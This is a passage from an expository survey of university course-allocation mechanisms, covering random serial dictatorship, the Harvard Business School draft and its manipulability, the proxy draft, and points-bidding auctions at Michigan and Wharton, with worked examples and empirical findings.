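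The theorems distinguish serial dictatorships, where students choose in an order fixed in advance, from sequential dictatorships, where the order may depend on what earlier students took. In a sequential dictatorship, for example, Ann might always choose first, followed by Bob if she takes organic chemistry and by Carol if she doesn't.

*Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments* (Papai, 2001) proved one version, and the journal article *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001) restated it with a different condition in place of efficiency. *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (Ehlers and Klaus, 2003) and *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations* (Hatfield, 2009) proved the other versions.

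| Theorem | Setting | Conditions that leave only sequential dictatorships | What narrows these to serial dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papai, working paper | Any number of objects each; an object's value may depend on the others held | Strategy-proof, nonbossy, Pareto efficient | Strong nonbossiness instead of nonbossiness |
| *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* | More than one object each | Strategy-proof, nonbossy, citizen sovereignty | A stronger criterion instead of nonbossiness |
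| Ehlers and Klaus | More than one object each; people may discard objects | Pareto efficient, coalitionally strategy-proof | Adding resource-monotonicity |
| Hatfield | Everyone fills a quota exactly; responsive preferences | Strategy-proof, nonbossy, Pareto efficient | Adding neutrality |

Citizen sovereignty means that every possible assignment results from some set of reports. Coalitional strategy-proofness means that no group can gain by misreporting together. It also rules out bossiness, in which a student can change another's schedule without changing her own, because she could misreport to help a friend. Resource-monotonicity means that adding objects leaves nobody worse off, and neutrality means that relabelling the courses relabels the result in the same way.

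Hatfield's setting is the closest to a degree programme in which everyone takes five courses. Ruling out complements does not make room for fairer mechanisms, even though it leaves students fewer possible lies to tell. This result carries over to more general preferences.

The remaining option, as Papai points out, is a bossy mechanism, but the easy examples are no fairer. Suppose Ann chooses first, and the order of everyone else depends on how she ranked two schedules she didn't get. Nobody can gain by lying and the result is efficient, but Ann still takes whatever she likes. Other bossy mechanisms might be fairer. It also isn't obvious that a university should object to bossiness itself. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, questions the interpretations that economists have proposed for the condition.

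Dropping efficiency instead gives a designer little extra freedom. In *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) studied deterministic mechanisms that may leave some objects unassigned. They proved that for strict preferences, under mild conditions on the range of preferences people may have, the only strategy-proof, nonbossy and neutral mechanisms are serial-quota mechanisms, in which people choose in a fixed order, each up to a fixed number of objects. A designer can shrink the early choosers' quotas but can't make the quotas depend on anyone's preferences.

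Hatfield concluded that in many applications the best procedure "may well be a random serial dictatorship", even if people don't consider it fair. Azevedo and Budish offer SP-L partly as a way around this conclusion. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) compares six mechanisms for assigning bundles and lists RSD as the only one that is exactly strategy-proof. But RSD fails the paper's fairness tests, including a weak one that requires only that a person's envy would disappear if the other person gave up a single object.

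### Callousness

Budish and Cantillon call the main drawback of RSD for students "callousness". Suppose Ann and Bob each take two of four courses, and each course has one seat. Ann ranks the courses a, b, c, d, and Bob ranks them b, a, c, d. Under RSD, whoever wins the draw takes both a and b, including the other's first choice, and the other is left with c and d. If they instead took turns and reversed the order in the second round, Ann would get a and Bob would get b, then the loser of the draw would get c and the winner would get d.

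The RSD outcome is Pareto efficient, because the winner won't give up a or b for c or d. Before the draw, however, both students should prefer taking turns. Let a student's values for her first to fourth choices be $v_1 > v_2 > v_3 > v_4$, and suppose that she simply adds them up and is neutral towards risk. Her expected value is

$$\text{RSD: } \tfrac12(v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4), \qquad \text{taking turns: } v_1+\tfrac12(v_3+v_4),$$

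so taking turns is better by $\tfrac12(v_1 - v_2)$. With values of 10, 6, 3 and 1, that is 12 against 10. The winner of an RSD draw takes her second choice without regard to the fact that it is the other student's first, and what she gains is less than what the other loses. Aversion to risk would strengthen the case for taking turns, but the argument doesn't need it.

Students who value two courses only as a pair are an exception. RSD gives Ann a 50% chance of getting both a and b, while taking turns gives her no chance. If each course is worthless to her without the other, she should prefer RSD.

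A larger market doesn't cure callousness. Budish and Cantillon consider $S$ students who each take $m$ courses, with $mS$ single-seat courses, random preferences and truthful reports. The expected share of students who get their favourite course is

$$1-\frac{S-1}{2S} \;\text{ under RSD}, \qquad 1-\frac{S-1}{2Sm} \;\text{ when they take turns.}$$

As $S$ grows, the RSD share falls towards one half regardless of how many courses each student takes, while the share under turn-taking approaches 95 percent when each student takes ten. When each student takes only one course ($m = 1$), the two mechanisms are the same, so the problem doesn't arise in assigning children to schools.

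How much this matters in practice varies. At the Technical University of Munich, where students wanted at most four tutorial groups each, *Assigning Course Schedules* found that RSD and a randomized alternative differed little on measures such as average rank, but that RSD produced substantial envy. Where seniors choose first, most of the harm falls on younger students. Kornbluth and Kushnir simulated a change from the seniority version to a mechanism with nearly equal budgets of artificial money. The change gave 1,223 of 1,565 first-year students a different schedule, with an average improvement of 9 percent, but affected the schedules of only 62 of 1,425 fourth-years.

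### Truthful reports in a simulation

Under RSD, truthful reporting is the equilibrium prediction whatever the simulated students believe about one another, so a simulation doesn't need to compute an equilibrium. Students take their best available schedules in a random order, and the researcher averages the results over many such orders. The Munich researchers did this to imitate first-come, first-served registration.

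Nonbossiness also makes it safer to assume truthful reports. If a student omits a course that is too popular for her to get and this doesn't change her schedule, it doesn't change anyone else's either, so a simulation can ignore such omissions without changing its results. But people also make mistakes that lose them a course, even under strategy-proof mechanisms, and a simulation can't safely ignore those.

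However, a researcher comparing RSD with a manipulable mechanism can't assume truthful reports for both. Budish and Cantillon ran RSD on the Harvard students' survey answers, but ran the school's own turn-taking mechanism on the students' official, strategic rankings. Most students did better on the study's main measures under the school's mechanism, even with strategic reports, than under truthful RSD.

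## The Harvard Business School draft: manipulable at any size

Under random serial dictatorship, students choose in a random order, and each chooses her whole schedule before the next student gets any courses. Harvard Business School has avoided this since the mid-1990s by having its second-year students take turns choosing one course at a time. Each student submits a ranking of up to 30 elective courses, and a computer puts the students in a random order. In the first round, the computer goes down the order and gives each student the highest-ranked course on her list that still has a seat. It reverses direction every round, so the student who chose last in the first round chooses first in the second, and it stops after ten rounds. Economists call this a draft, after the drafts in which North American sports leagues assign teams the rights to new players.

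After the last round, students can exchange courses they received for others that still have empty seats. The computer doesn't look for swaps between students.

The draft works well if everyone ranks the courses truthfully. Everyone gets a first course before anyone gets a second, and no student picks ahead of another in every round. But a student wastes an early turn if she uses it on a course that would still have had seats later.

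### A worked example

Budish and Cantillon illustrate this with an example in which each student takes two of four courses. The students fall into three equally large groups, and each course has seats for two thirds of all students.

| Group | True ranking | Schedule if everyone is truthful | Schedule if all of group B rank course 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 (chance 2/3) or 2 and 3 (1/3) |
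| B | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 (2/3) or 2 and 3 (1/3) |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 (2/3) or 3 and 4 (1/3) |

With truthful reports, groups A and C take every seat in course 1 in the first round, while group B takes half the seats in course 2. In the second round, group A takes the other half of course 2. Group B wants course 1, but it is full, so group B takes course 3.

A student in group B has wasted her first turn, because course 2 would still have had a seat for her in the second round. Suppose that she alone puts course 1 first. With $k$ students in each group and $2k$ seats in each course, $2k+1$ students now ask for course 1 in the first round, and she misses it only if she comes last among them. Even then she gets courses 2 and 3, as she would have by being truthful. The lie therefore never hurts her, and it gets her both her favourite courses with probability

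$$\frac{2k}{2k+1}.$$

The gain is 67 percent with three students and 99.8 percent with 900, so it grows with the size of the market. Budish and Cantillon had already argued in an early abstract, *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, that students' incentive to exaggerate how much they like popular courses does not vanish in large markets.

The example fixes the size of each group, but the draft also fails the SP-L test, which uses random draws from a full-support distribution. In a large market the groups' shares are nearly fixed, and adding a small share of students with each of the other possible rankings only slightly changes when the courses fill. A group B student's chance of getting both favourites stays close to 1 if she lies and close to 0 if she reports truthfully, however many students there are, so she gains from lying even as a price taker.

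If everyone in group B lies, the result is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the students' attitudes to risk. Two thirds of all students get their best schedule, the same share as under truthful reports, but the remaining third do worse on average. Under truthful reports, the students who miss their best schedule are all in group B and get their first and third choices. In the equilibrium, those who miss it in groups A and C get only their second and third choices.

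### How little a student needs to know

A course is popular if it sometimes runs out of seats, and unpopular if it never does. Budish and Cantillon prove that a student who knows only which courses are popular can misreport safely. She lists her ten favourite courses with the popular ones first, keeping her true order within each group. If preferences are responsive and the market is so large that her requests don't affect when courses fill, this report is never worse for her than the truth, whatever the random order, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

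Suppose a student takes four courses and likes A, B, C and D best, in that order. A and C never fill, while B and D both fill during the third round. If she is truthful, she gets A, B and C in the first three rounds, but D is full by the fourth and she has to take her fifth choice. If she submits B, D, A, C, she gets all four.

In the proof, the student moves one unpopular course at a time down to the end of her top ten. She can still get that course later, and she asks one round earlier for every course she moved it past. Her schedule either stays the same or gains a course from her top ten in place of one from outside it.

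Harvard gave students the information they needed to manipulate the draft by holding a compulsory trial run in May, then publishing the enrolment in each course and how many times oversubscribed each full course was. Economists understand the draft's weakness well, so it is also a good test case for software that searches for profitable misreports.

### Two cases in which truth is an equilibrium

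If all students have identical preferences, truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Courses fill in the order everyone ranks them, so a student who moves a course up her list risks losing a better one that fills sooner.

Truthful reporting is also an equilibrium when preferences are independent. Budish and Cantillon use "independent" to mean that all the popular courses are in equal demand at every rank and that every student prefers each of them to every unpopular course. The popular courses then all fill at the same time, so a student has no reason to ask for one before another. The *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011), written for the published version, adds a mixture of the two cases, in which everyone agrees on which block of courses is best and which comes next, but demand is even within each block.

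Students gain from misreporting when they partly agree about which courses are good but have different favourites, as is probably the case at most schools. A simulation that draws each student's taste for each course independently from one distribution, and makes all classes the same size, does not reproduce these conditions, so the draft will look harmless in it.

### An equilibrium that hurts everyone

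A student who tells the simple lie still has to decide how to order the popular courses. The best order depends on when she expects each to fill, how much more she likes one than another, and how she feels about risk. Another of Budish and Cantillon's examples shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 students take two courses each. Course A has 600 seats, course B has 800, and no other course fills.

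- 300 students like A best and B second.
- 400 like B best and A second.
- 300 like B best and prefer the courses that never fill to A.

If everyone is truthful, the first 300 students all get A, and a third of them also get B. If these 300 instead rank B first because they expect it to fill in the first round, all 1,000 students ask for B at once, and it does fill that round. Each of the 300 then has a 66 percent chance of getting both courses, a 20 percent chance of getting only A, and a 14 percent chance of getting only B.

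If they value these three outcomes at 4, 3.4 and 0.8, they average about 3.42. Any one of them who alone went back to reporting truthfully would get slightly less, 3.40, because she would be certain of A but have no chance of B. If everyone were truthful, they would average 3.60. The other two groups lose as well, because more students are competing for B in the first round.

With these values, truthful reporting is an equilibrium too. If everyone else is truthful, any one of the 300 who ranks B first instead averages only 3.2. The same preferences could therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what the students expect of one another. A researcher simulating equilibrium behaviour in the draft has to choose which equilibrium to use.

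### What Harvard students did

Budish and Cantillon's data cover the electives for 2005–06. In early May 2005 the school invited students to name their five favourite courses, and 460 did. In mid-July, 916 students submitted the rankings used in the draft, which assigned 9,269 seats. In January 2006 the researchers polled students, 163 of whom ranked up to 30 courses. The archive entry *Replication data for: The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2012) lists both truthful and strategic preferences.

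Demand in July differed significantly from demand in the May poll for 41 of 83 courses. Among the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed in the trial run, demand rose for seven and fell for none. Among the other 71, it fell for 34 and rose for none. Students moved the crowded courses up their lists and the uncrowded ones down, as the theory predicts.

In the 2010 working paper, Budish and Cantillon also tested whether each student's July ranking could be a best response, taking her May answers as her true preferences. To pass, she had to rank each popular course among her five favourites ahead of all unpopular courses, unless she was certain to get that popular course anyway or could not have got it even by ranking it higher. Of the 456 students tested, 82.2 percent passed.

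The figure shows that few students made the obvious mistake of wasting early turns. It doesn't measure how many misreported, because a truthful student whose favourites were all popular would pass. Passing also doesn't show that a student chose the best possible order for her popular courses. Of the 97 course requests that failed the test, 59 were for courses that were no longer on the student's list by July, probably because she had changed her mind. Another 30 were consistent with a mistaken belief, based on the trial run, about which courses would fill.

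### Were the survey answers true?

All these results depend on students having answered the May poll truthfully. Budish and Cantillon first argue that the administration asked for true preferences and students had no compelling reason to give anything else. That is mostly right, although the school used the poll to adjust the capacity of some courses and showed students the anonymous results. A student could have exaggerated her interest in a course to get it more seats, or hidden her interest to avoid attracting rivals, but one student among 900 would have gained little from either.

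The January poll provides better evidence because strategic exaggeration should have disappeared once the seats were assigned, while preferences should have stayed changed if students had learned something new about the courses or talked one another into liking them. January demand differed from May demand for only 16 percent of courses, compared with 49 percent for July, and the differences had no clear relation to popularity. Some of the drop may reflect the smaller January sample, which makes differences harder to detect. But the two most oversubscribed courses received 38.6 percent of first choices in May, 50.0 percent in July and 42.2 percent in January. Most of the July rise was temporary, as expected from strategic exaggeration, and the remainder looks like a real change in taste.

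The researchers also ran a simulation that uses no survey at all. It has 1,000 students who take ten courses each, and 100 courses with 120 seats. Student $s$ values course $c$ at

$$v_{sc} = v_c + \epsilon_{sc},$$

where $v_c$ is a quality on which everyone agrees and $\epsilon_{sc}$ is her personal taste, both drawn evenly between 0 and 1. When she misreports, she ranks courses as if her values were $2v_c + \epsilon_{sc}$, which gives too much weight to what everyone likes. Take a student whose personal taste is 0.3 for a course of quality 0.9 and 0.8 for a course of quality 0.5. She truly prefers the second course, by 1.3 to 1.2, but ranks the first one higher, by 2.1 to 1.8. In this simulation, misreporting cut the share of students who got their favourite course from 99.1 to 86.5 percent. The rule is a crude stand-in for exaggeration and not an equilibrium, but it shows that the direction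 of the main result doesn't depend on the poll.

### What the misreporting cost

To measure the harm, Budish and Cantillon needed a full list of each student's true preferences. They put the student's five May choices first, then added her other courses in the order of her July ranking. This method understates misreporting because it treats everything below fifth place as truthful, but it can also overstate it by counting changes of mind between May and July as misreporting. The published version corrects for the most likely changes of mind by removing those courses from the students' true lists. Budish and Cantillon then ran the draft on both the true lists and the July rankings, and ran random serial dictatorship on the true lists.

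| Mechanism and reports | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses | Students who get all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, truthful | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft, as students actually reported | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship, truthful | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

A lower average rank is better, and the best possible is 5.5. The 82.2 percent in the table is unrelated to the 82.2 percent of students who passed the best-response test.

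These are the published figures. The 2010 working paper, which did not correct for changes of mind, had 83, 60 and 47 percent in the first column and 7.76, 8.35 and 8.94 in the second. The order of the three is the same, but the earlier estimate of how much misreporting worsened the average rank was nearly twice as large, so the size of the harm is less certain than its direction. In the published appendix, the share of students who get their favourite course under the actual reports is 65.0 percent if every discrepancy is attributed to a change of mind, and 59.7 percent if every one is attributed to a strategic mistake.

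Misreporting does harm in two ways, one of which is congestion. In the working paper, the 12 most oversubscribed courses filled after 2.61 rounds on average, instead of 3.78 under truthful reports. The students hurt most are those who like these courses best, because a student can't exaggerate her liking for a course she already ranks first.

The other is waste, because a student who gambles on a popular course may lose one she likes better and end up with a course that someone else would gladly swap with her. In the working paper, mutually beneficial one-for-one swaps could have reallocated 15 percent of the seats and involved 84 percent of the students. Stricter definitions of a beneficial swap bring the share of seats down to 6 percent. Under truthful reports there would have been no such swaps, because a student wants to trade her course for another only if the other filled before she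 took hers. A ring of students could all gain by passing their courses along only if each course had filled before the next, all the way round to the first, which is impossible.

Rankings of single courses don't fully determine how a student values whole schedules, so they can't always show whether misreporting harmed her. Budish and Cantillon therefore looked for students who would be better off under one set of reports, truthful or actual, for any responsive preferences consistent with their rankings. They drew 100 random orders and, for each order, computed every student's schedule under truthful and actual reports. They counted a student as harmed by misreporting if they could pair each of her truthful-play schedules with a different actual-play schedule that was certainly no better. Under the appendix's three alternative treatments of the data, 38 to 41 percent of students were harmed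 and 7 to 13 percent gained. The test could not classify about half.

### The comparison with random serial dictatorship

Budish and Cantillon attribute the draft's advantage over truthful random serial dictatorship to the callousness described earlier. In the working paper, more than 17 percent of students got courses with an average rank worse than 12 under random serial dictatorship, compared with 1 percent under the draft.

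Whether a student prefers the draft to the dictatorship depends on what she cares about. Across the same three treatments, 81 to 93 percent of students prefer the draft if they are risk-neutral and care about the average rank of their courses, and 76 to 83 percent do if they care above all about getting their favourite course. But if one assumes only that preferences are responsive, the comparison is indeterminate for about 98 percent of students, since a student who cares only about getting her ten favourites should prefer the dictatorship. Bissias and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the draft remains highly efficient despite misreporting. That description is fair if the draft is compared with the dictatorship, but generous if it is compared with the same draft under truthful reports.

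Budish and Cantillon think Harvard would have been wrong to insist on strategy-proofness, but that it should look for something better than a draft that rewards lying.

### The proxy draft

The published article proposes such a mechanism, the proxy draft. Students submit rankings of individual courses, a computer draws the random order, and a proxy then plays the draft strategically for each student. The Budish and Cantillon appendix describes how the proxy chooses, given the times at which the courses will fill. The proxy starts with the student's favourite course and reserves the latest of her turns at which that course will still have a seat. It then does the same for her second favourite, using her remaining turns, and so on down her list, skipping any course she can't get.

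Suppose a student has four turns, at times 0.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.8, where 1.8 means four fifths of the way through the second round. She likes A, B, C and D best, in that order. A fills at time 2.5, B at 1.0 and D at 2.0, while C never fills. The proxy reserves her turn at 2.2 for A, 0.2 for B, 3.8 for C and 1.8 for D, and she gets all four. If she had entered her true ranking in the ordinary draft, she would have taken A at 0.2 and C at 1.8, and missed B and D.

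The proxy never gives up a better course for a worse one, so if a student's preferences are responsive, it gets her the best schedule her turns allow. Submitting a false ranking only makes the proxy pursue the wrong courses. The proof assumes that no single student affects when courses fill. This is exactly true only in an idealized market with infinitely many students, so the guarantee is approximate in a real school.

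These proxies act after the computer has drawn the order, so they face no uncertainty and need only a ranking of courses, whereas the proxies in Azevedo and Budish's construction theorem need students' utilities.

Working out when the courses will fill is harder, since the fill times and the proxies' choices depend on each other. Budish and Cantillon start from the times under truthful play, let every proxy respond, rerun the draft to get new times, and repeat until the times stop changing. When the times don't settle, the researchers shift them by a random amount and continue. With the Harvard data they always found a solution, usually within a few tries.

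In simulations over 100 random orders, the proxy draft did better on average than the draft with students' actual reports, but worse than the draft with truthful ones. Among risk-neutral students who care about average rank, 60 percent preferred the proxy draft and 39 percent preferred the actual outcome. The proxies still pick popular courses early, so congestion remains. But their strategies use the correct fill time for each course, without the risk of misjudging it, so they leave no mutually beneficial one-for-one swaps. In a large market, a simulation of the proxy draft can assume truthful reports if it also computes the proxies' strategies, but a simulation of the original draft needs a model of how students misreport.

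## Bidding points auctions: why even price takers misreport

Many other business schools give students points instead of turns. A student can waste points much as she can waste an early turn in the Harvard draft. She divides a fixed budget of points among the courses she wants, and she loses any points she bids beyond what she needed to get into a course.

Sönmez and Ünver (2010) analysed the University of Michigan business school's version in *Course Bidding at Business Schools*. A computer ranks all students' bids in a single list from highest to lowest, breaking ties by lottery. It then works down the list, honouring each bid if the course still has a seat and the student still has room in her schedule. The clearing price of a full course is the lowest bid that won a seat, and a course with empty seats has a price of zero. Columbia, Yale, Princeton, Northwestern's Kellogg school and Berkeley's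 Haas school ran variants.

In one of Sönmez and Ünver's examples, four students each take two courses and have 100 points. Course A has three seats, B has two and C has four.

| Student | Bid for A | Bid for B | Bid for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 38 | 2 | A and B |
| 2 | 48 | 22 | 30 | A and C |
| 3 | 47 | 28 | 25 | A and C |
| 4 | 45 | 35 | 20 | B and C |

The clearing prices are 47, 35 and 0. Student 4 missed A by two points while bidding 20 on a course whose clearing price was 0. If she had moved four of those points to A, she would have won both A and B.

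### One bid with two jobs

Sönmez and Ünver attribute the auction's problems to the two functions of each bid. A bid determines the strength of the student's claim to a seat, and it also stands in for her preferences, because the computer processes her higher bids first and so fills her schedule with the courses she bid most for. These functions conflict whenever a student likes a course that few others want.

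The schools' instructions reflect the conflict. The University of Colorado's law school told students that by dividing their points "you express the strength of your preferences". Columbia and Haas advised them to "bid a token point or two" on courses they did not expect to fill. Haas also cancelled courses whose bids showed too little demand, so a student who followed its advice made her favourite uncrowded course look unwanted.

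Azevedo and Budish assume that a student's value for a schedule is the sum of her values for its courses. They treat her bids as reports of those values, so a truthful bid on a course equals her value for it. Suppose there are only two courses, A and B, and a student has room for both. She values A at 70 and B at 30, and the clearing prices are 40 for A and 45 for B. If she bids truthfully, she wins A with 30 points to spare and misses B by 15. If she bids 50 on each, she wins both, and the value of her schedule rises from 70 to 100.

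She gains without moving the prices. Suppose that 30 percent of students are expected to bid more than 40 for A, another 10 percent to bid exactly 40, and that A has seats for 35 percent. The price of A is then 40. Suppose also that the same shares apply to B at 45, and that every other possible report has a small probability within these shares. In a large random group, the prices will almost certainly be 40 and 45 whatever she bids. She therefore still gains 30 however many students there are, so the auction is not SP-L.

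Azevedo and Budish's proof uses a harsher case, in which a student likes three courses equally and each has a clearing price of two thirds of her budget. She gets nothing if she truthfully bids a third of her budget on each, but she gets one of the courses if she bids her whole budget on it.

A student doesn't need to know the exact prices to gain in this way. Michigan's bidding page listed every course's past clearing prices, which students could use to make rough forecasts. Sönmez and Ünver give an example of a student with such forecasts. She has 1,001 points, can take up to five of six courses, and values her favourite at 150 and each of the others at 100. The favourite never fills. She believes that a bid of 200 points would get her into each of the others with a probability of 70 percent and a bid of 250 with a probability of 80 percent, independently across courses, and that each extra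 point raises the probability by less than the one before.

Her best bid is one point on her favourite and 200 on each of the others, which gives her an expected value of 474.8. If she bid in proportion to her values, she would put 231 points on the favourite and 154 on each of the others. A bid of 154 would succeed at most 61 percent of the time, so her expected value would be at most about 446.

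The strategic bid is risky. There is a 17 percent chance that she wins all five other courses, so her schedule is full by the time the computer reaches her one-point bid for her favourite. She then loses her favourite, although it has empty seats and her bid was high enough. Sönmez and Ünver conclude that the auction is not really a market, because in a market she could have bought her favourite at that price and dropped one of the others.

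### Students who win nothing

Budish gives a more general explanation of what goes wrong. If points are worth nothing after the auction, a student with budget $b$ who faces prices $p$ should receive the best schedule $x$ that she can afford:

$$\max_x\; u(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x \le b.$$

The auction instead gives her the schedule that would be best if leftover points were as valuable to her as courses:

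$$\max_x\; \big[u(x) - p \cdot x\big].$$

In the second formula, a student gets a course only if her stated value for it exceeds its price. In Budish's example, Alice has 1,000 points and truthfully bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on four courses, whose prices turn out to be 900, 250, 100 and 75. She could have afforded the first and third courses together, but each of her bids is below the course's price, so she wins nothing and is left with 1,000 points she can't use.

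The second formula makes sense for real money because a bidder who loses every auction can spend the cash elsewhere. Budish notes that points would work like real money if students could carry them over between terms forever. Kellogg let students carry points over between quarters and charged winners only the clearing price, but leftover points still became worthless in the last quarter.

### Asking for rankings as well

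Sönmez and Ünver propose to separate the two functions by asking each student for a ranking of courses in addition to her bids. The computer then runs a version of deferred acceptance, the matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962:

1. Each student applies to her highest-ranked courses, as many as she can take.
2. Each course provisionally keeps the applicants who bid most for it, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
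3. Rejected students apply to their next choices. Each course compares the new applicants with those it is holding and again keeps the highest bidders.
4. When no course rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

Under this procedure, bids determine only who gets into a full course. In the six-course example, the student's single point now gets her into her favourite course, and she gives up one of the other five if her bids clear all of them. With the same bids, her expected value rises from 474.8 to 483.2.

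Sönmez and Ünver prove that a price taker can't do better than ranking courses truthfully. For any given bids and prices, the courses she can get into are fixed, and a truthful ranking gets her the best schedule from those courses. The proof covers timetable conflicts and alternatives, such as two sections of the same course, as long as students can state them, but it doesn't cover complements. If even one student wants two courses only as a pair, there may be no prices at which every student gets the best schedule her bids allow.

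Bidding, however, is as strategic as before. In the example with values of 70 and 30, a student who ranks A above B still misses B by 15 points if she bids 70 and 30, and still wins both if she bids 50 and 50. In another of Sönmez and Ünver's examples, the change can even push bids further from preferences. A student needs one course and values her two options at 200 and 175. A bid of 300 points has a 70 percent chance of winning the first, and a bid of 500 has an 80 percent chance. A bid of 500 points has a 60 percent chance of winning the second, and a bid of 700 has a 90 percent chance.

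Under Michigan's rules she bids 501 on the first course and 500 on the second, because her higher bid must be on the course she wants the computer to process first. Once she can state her ranking separately from her bids, she bids 301 on the first course and 700 on the second. Her expected value rises from 181 to about 187, but she now bids more than twice as much on the course she likes less.

The fix therefore restores the incentive to be truthful only for rankings. Students still commit their points before they know the prices, so those who overspend on one course may lose another. The final assignment can then leave students with possible swaps that everyone involved would welcome.

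### Evidence from Michigan

Krishna and Ünver (2005), in *A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools*, measured how much the change would have helped real students. They studied Michigan's auction for spring 2004, in which 535 students had 1,000 points each and placed 5,665 bids on 135 course sections. Within hours after bidding closed, and before anyone knew the results, they emailed each student a list of the sections she had bid on and asked her to rank them. They received 489 replies.

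Only 82 of those students ranked the sections in the order of their bids, while 375 gave a different order and 32 reported ties. The emails listed sections from the highest bid to the lowest, so careless replies would have tended to make bids look more honest than they were. But the count of 375 probably overstates strategic bidding. The researchers compared rankings with bids after the tie-breaking lottery, so a student who bid the same amount on two sections could fail the test by chance. Students placed more than ten bids each on average, and a single change of mind was also enough to fail.

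The number of schedules the misleading bids affected matters more. Krishna and Ünver ran Michigan's rules and the Sönmez–Ünver procedure on the same bids and the same lottery draw. The second procedure also used the students' rankings. They counted a student as better off only if she received at least as many credits and ranked every new section higher than the one it replaced.

| Outcome under the Sönmez–Ünver procedure | Students |
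|---|---|
| Same schedule | 366 |
| Clearly better | 101 |
| Clearly worse | 2 |
| Can't tell | 20 |

Repeating the comparison with 1,000 other lottery draws gave almost the same averages. The two students who did worse had been lucky under the old rules, winning seats with low bids because higher bidders had filled their schedules with courses they liked less.

The comparison holds bids fixed, although students would bid differently if they could submit rankings. Sönmez and Ünver argue that, at the same prices, a student could submit her old bids, rank courses in the same order and get what she got before, so she should never expect to do worse. But if everyone changes their bids, prices will change too, and the number of students who benefit could differ from 101 in 489. The results also leave out the two-week add/drop period, when some students would have recovered a favourite course that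 still had seats.

The published version, *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools* (2008), adds laboratory experiments, in which the procedure with rankings was again more efficient. Subjects in groups of nine each bid 303 points for up to three of six courses and earned money according to the courses they won. On one instruction sheet, an unpopular course was worth 85 cents, three popular courses were worth 80 cents each, and the other two were worth almost nothing.

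According to the bidding history on that sheet, one point had always won the unpopular course, and 100 points had won each popular course 75 percent of the time. A subject who bids 100 on each popular course and one on each of the others has a 42 percent chance of winning all three popular courses, if the chances are independent. If she wins all three, she loses the 85-cent course under Michigan's rules. This costs her only five cents, but she also takes a seat in a popular course that another subject may have wanted much more.

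### Wharton's auction with trading rounds

Before it adopted Course Match in 2013, Wharton ran a more elaborate auction that let students buy and sell seats. *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) describes this auction and compares it with Course Match in the laboratory. In the first round, the $k$ highest bidders for a course with $k$ seats won them, and each paid the $(k+1)$th highest bid. Eight more rounds ran from the end of one semester to the beginning of the next. In each, students could offer to sell seats they held or bid for others, and the computer traded seats at the lowest price that balanced supply and demand, counting empty seats as offered at a price of zero.

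The first round resembles a Vickrey auction, in which the winner of an item pays the highest losing bid. With real money, bidders in such an auction can do no better than to bid their true values, because a bid affects whether they win but not the price. This argument assumes that a loser values the money she keeps, so it fails for points, as Budish and Kessler point out.

The trading rounds help somewhat. At first-round prices of 40 and 45, the student who bids 70 and 30 pays 40 for A and has 60 points left to bid on B in the next round. But she needs a seller or an empty seat, and she competes with other losing bidders who also have points left. According to Budish and Kessler, the first round mostly determined who got the popular courses. Resale also creates another reason to misreport, since a student can bid on a course she doesn't want if she expects its price to rise.

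Wharton's administrators worried about how easy the auction was to manipulate, according to Azevedo and Budish. Several other business schools have also replaced their bidding systems, as *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes.

### What a simulation needs instead of truthful bids

A simulation of a points auction can't simply have students bid in proportion to their values, because this makes them spend too much on courses that are cheap and too little on those that are just out of reach. One alternative is to model how they bid. Sönmez and Ünver's price-taking model is a good starting point because students need beliefs only about prices, which a researcher can estimate from past auctions. For each possible set of bids $b$, a simulated student works out

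$$\sum_{D} \Pr(D \mid b)\; u\big(S(D)\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of courses, $\Pr(D \mid b)$ is the probability that her bids are high enough for exactly those courses, and $S(D)$ is the schedule that the auction would then give her. She submits the bids with the highest total. With bids on eleven courses, about the average at Michigan, there are 2,048 such sets to consider.

The model doesn't require students' beliefs to match the prices that result. To represent experienced bidders, a researcher should replace the beliefs with the simulated prices and rerun the simulation until the two match closely. For a new auction with no price history, the initial beliefs are a guess, and the results may depend on them.

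The other alternative is to use real bids. This works well for replaying the same auction with a different lottery draw, but simulating another mechanism requires students' values, and the researcher then needs an argument about how bids reveal them. Suppose a student adds up her course values, has room for everything she bids on, and knows the chance of winning each course at every bid. If she divides her points optimally, then for every course $c$ on which she could gain or lose a little by shifting points,

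$$v_c \, f_c(b_c) = \lambda.$$

Here $v_c$ is her value for the course, $f_c(b_c)$ is how much one more point would raise her chance of winning it, and $\lambda$ is the same for all these courses. If one more point would raise her chance by 0.2 percentage points at one course and 0.1 at another, she must value the second course twice as much, even if she bid less on it.

The method reveals little about courses that a student was sure of getting. A one-point bid, the most common at Michigan, shows that she wanted the course but not whether it was her favourite or her last resort. A bid of zero could mean that she disliked the course or thought it out of reach. Studies that use bids to find out what students value in a course, such as *Bidding for classes course allocation under the Colorado College auction system*, have the same problem, because high bids partly reflect how much competition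 students expected. Krishna and Ünver's method of asking students for a ranking as soon as bidding closes avoids much of this problem, and Michigan needed only a few emails to do it.

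## Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes: strategy-proof in the large

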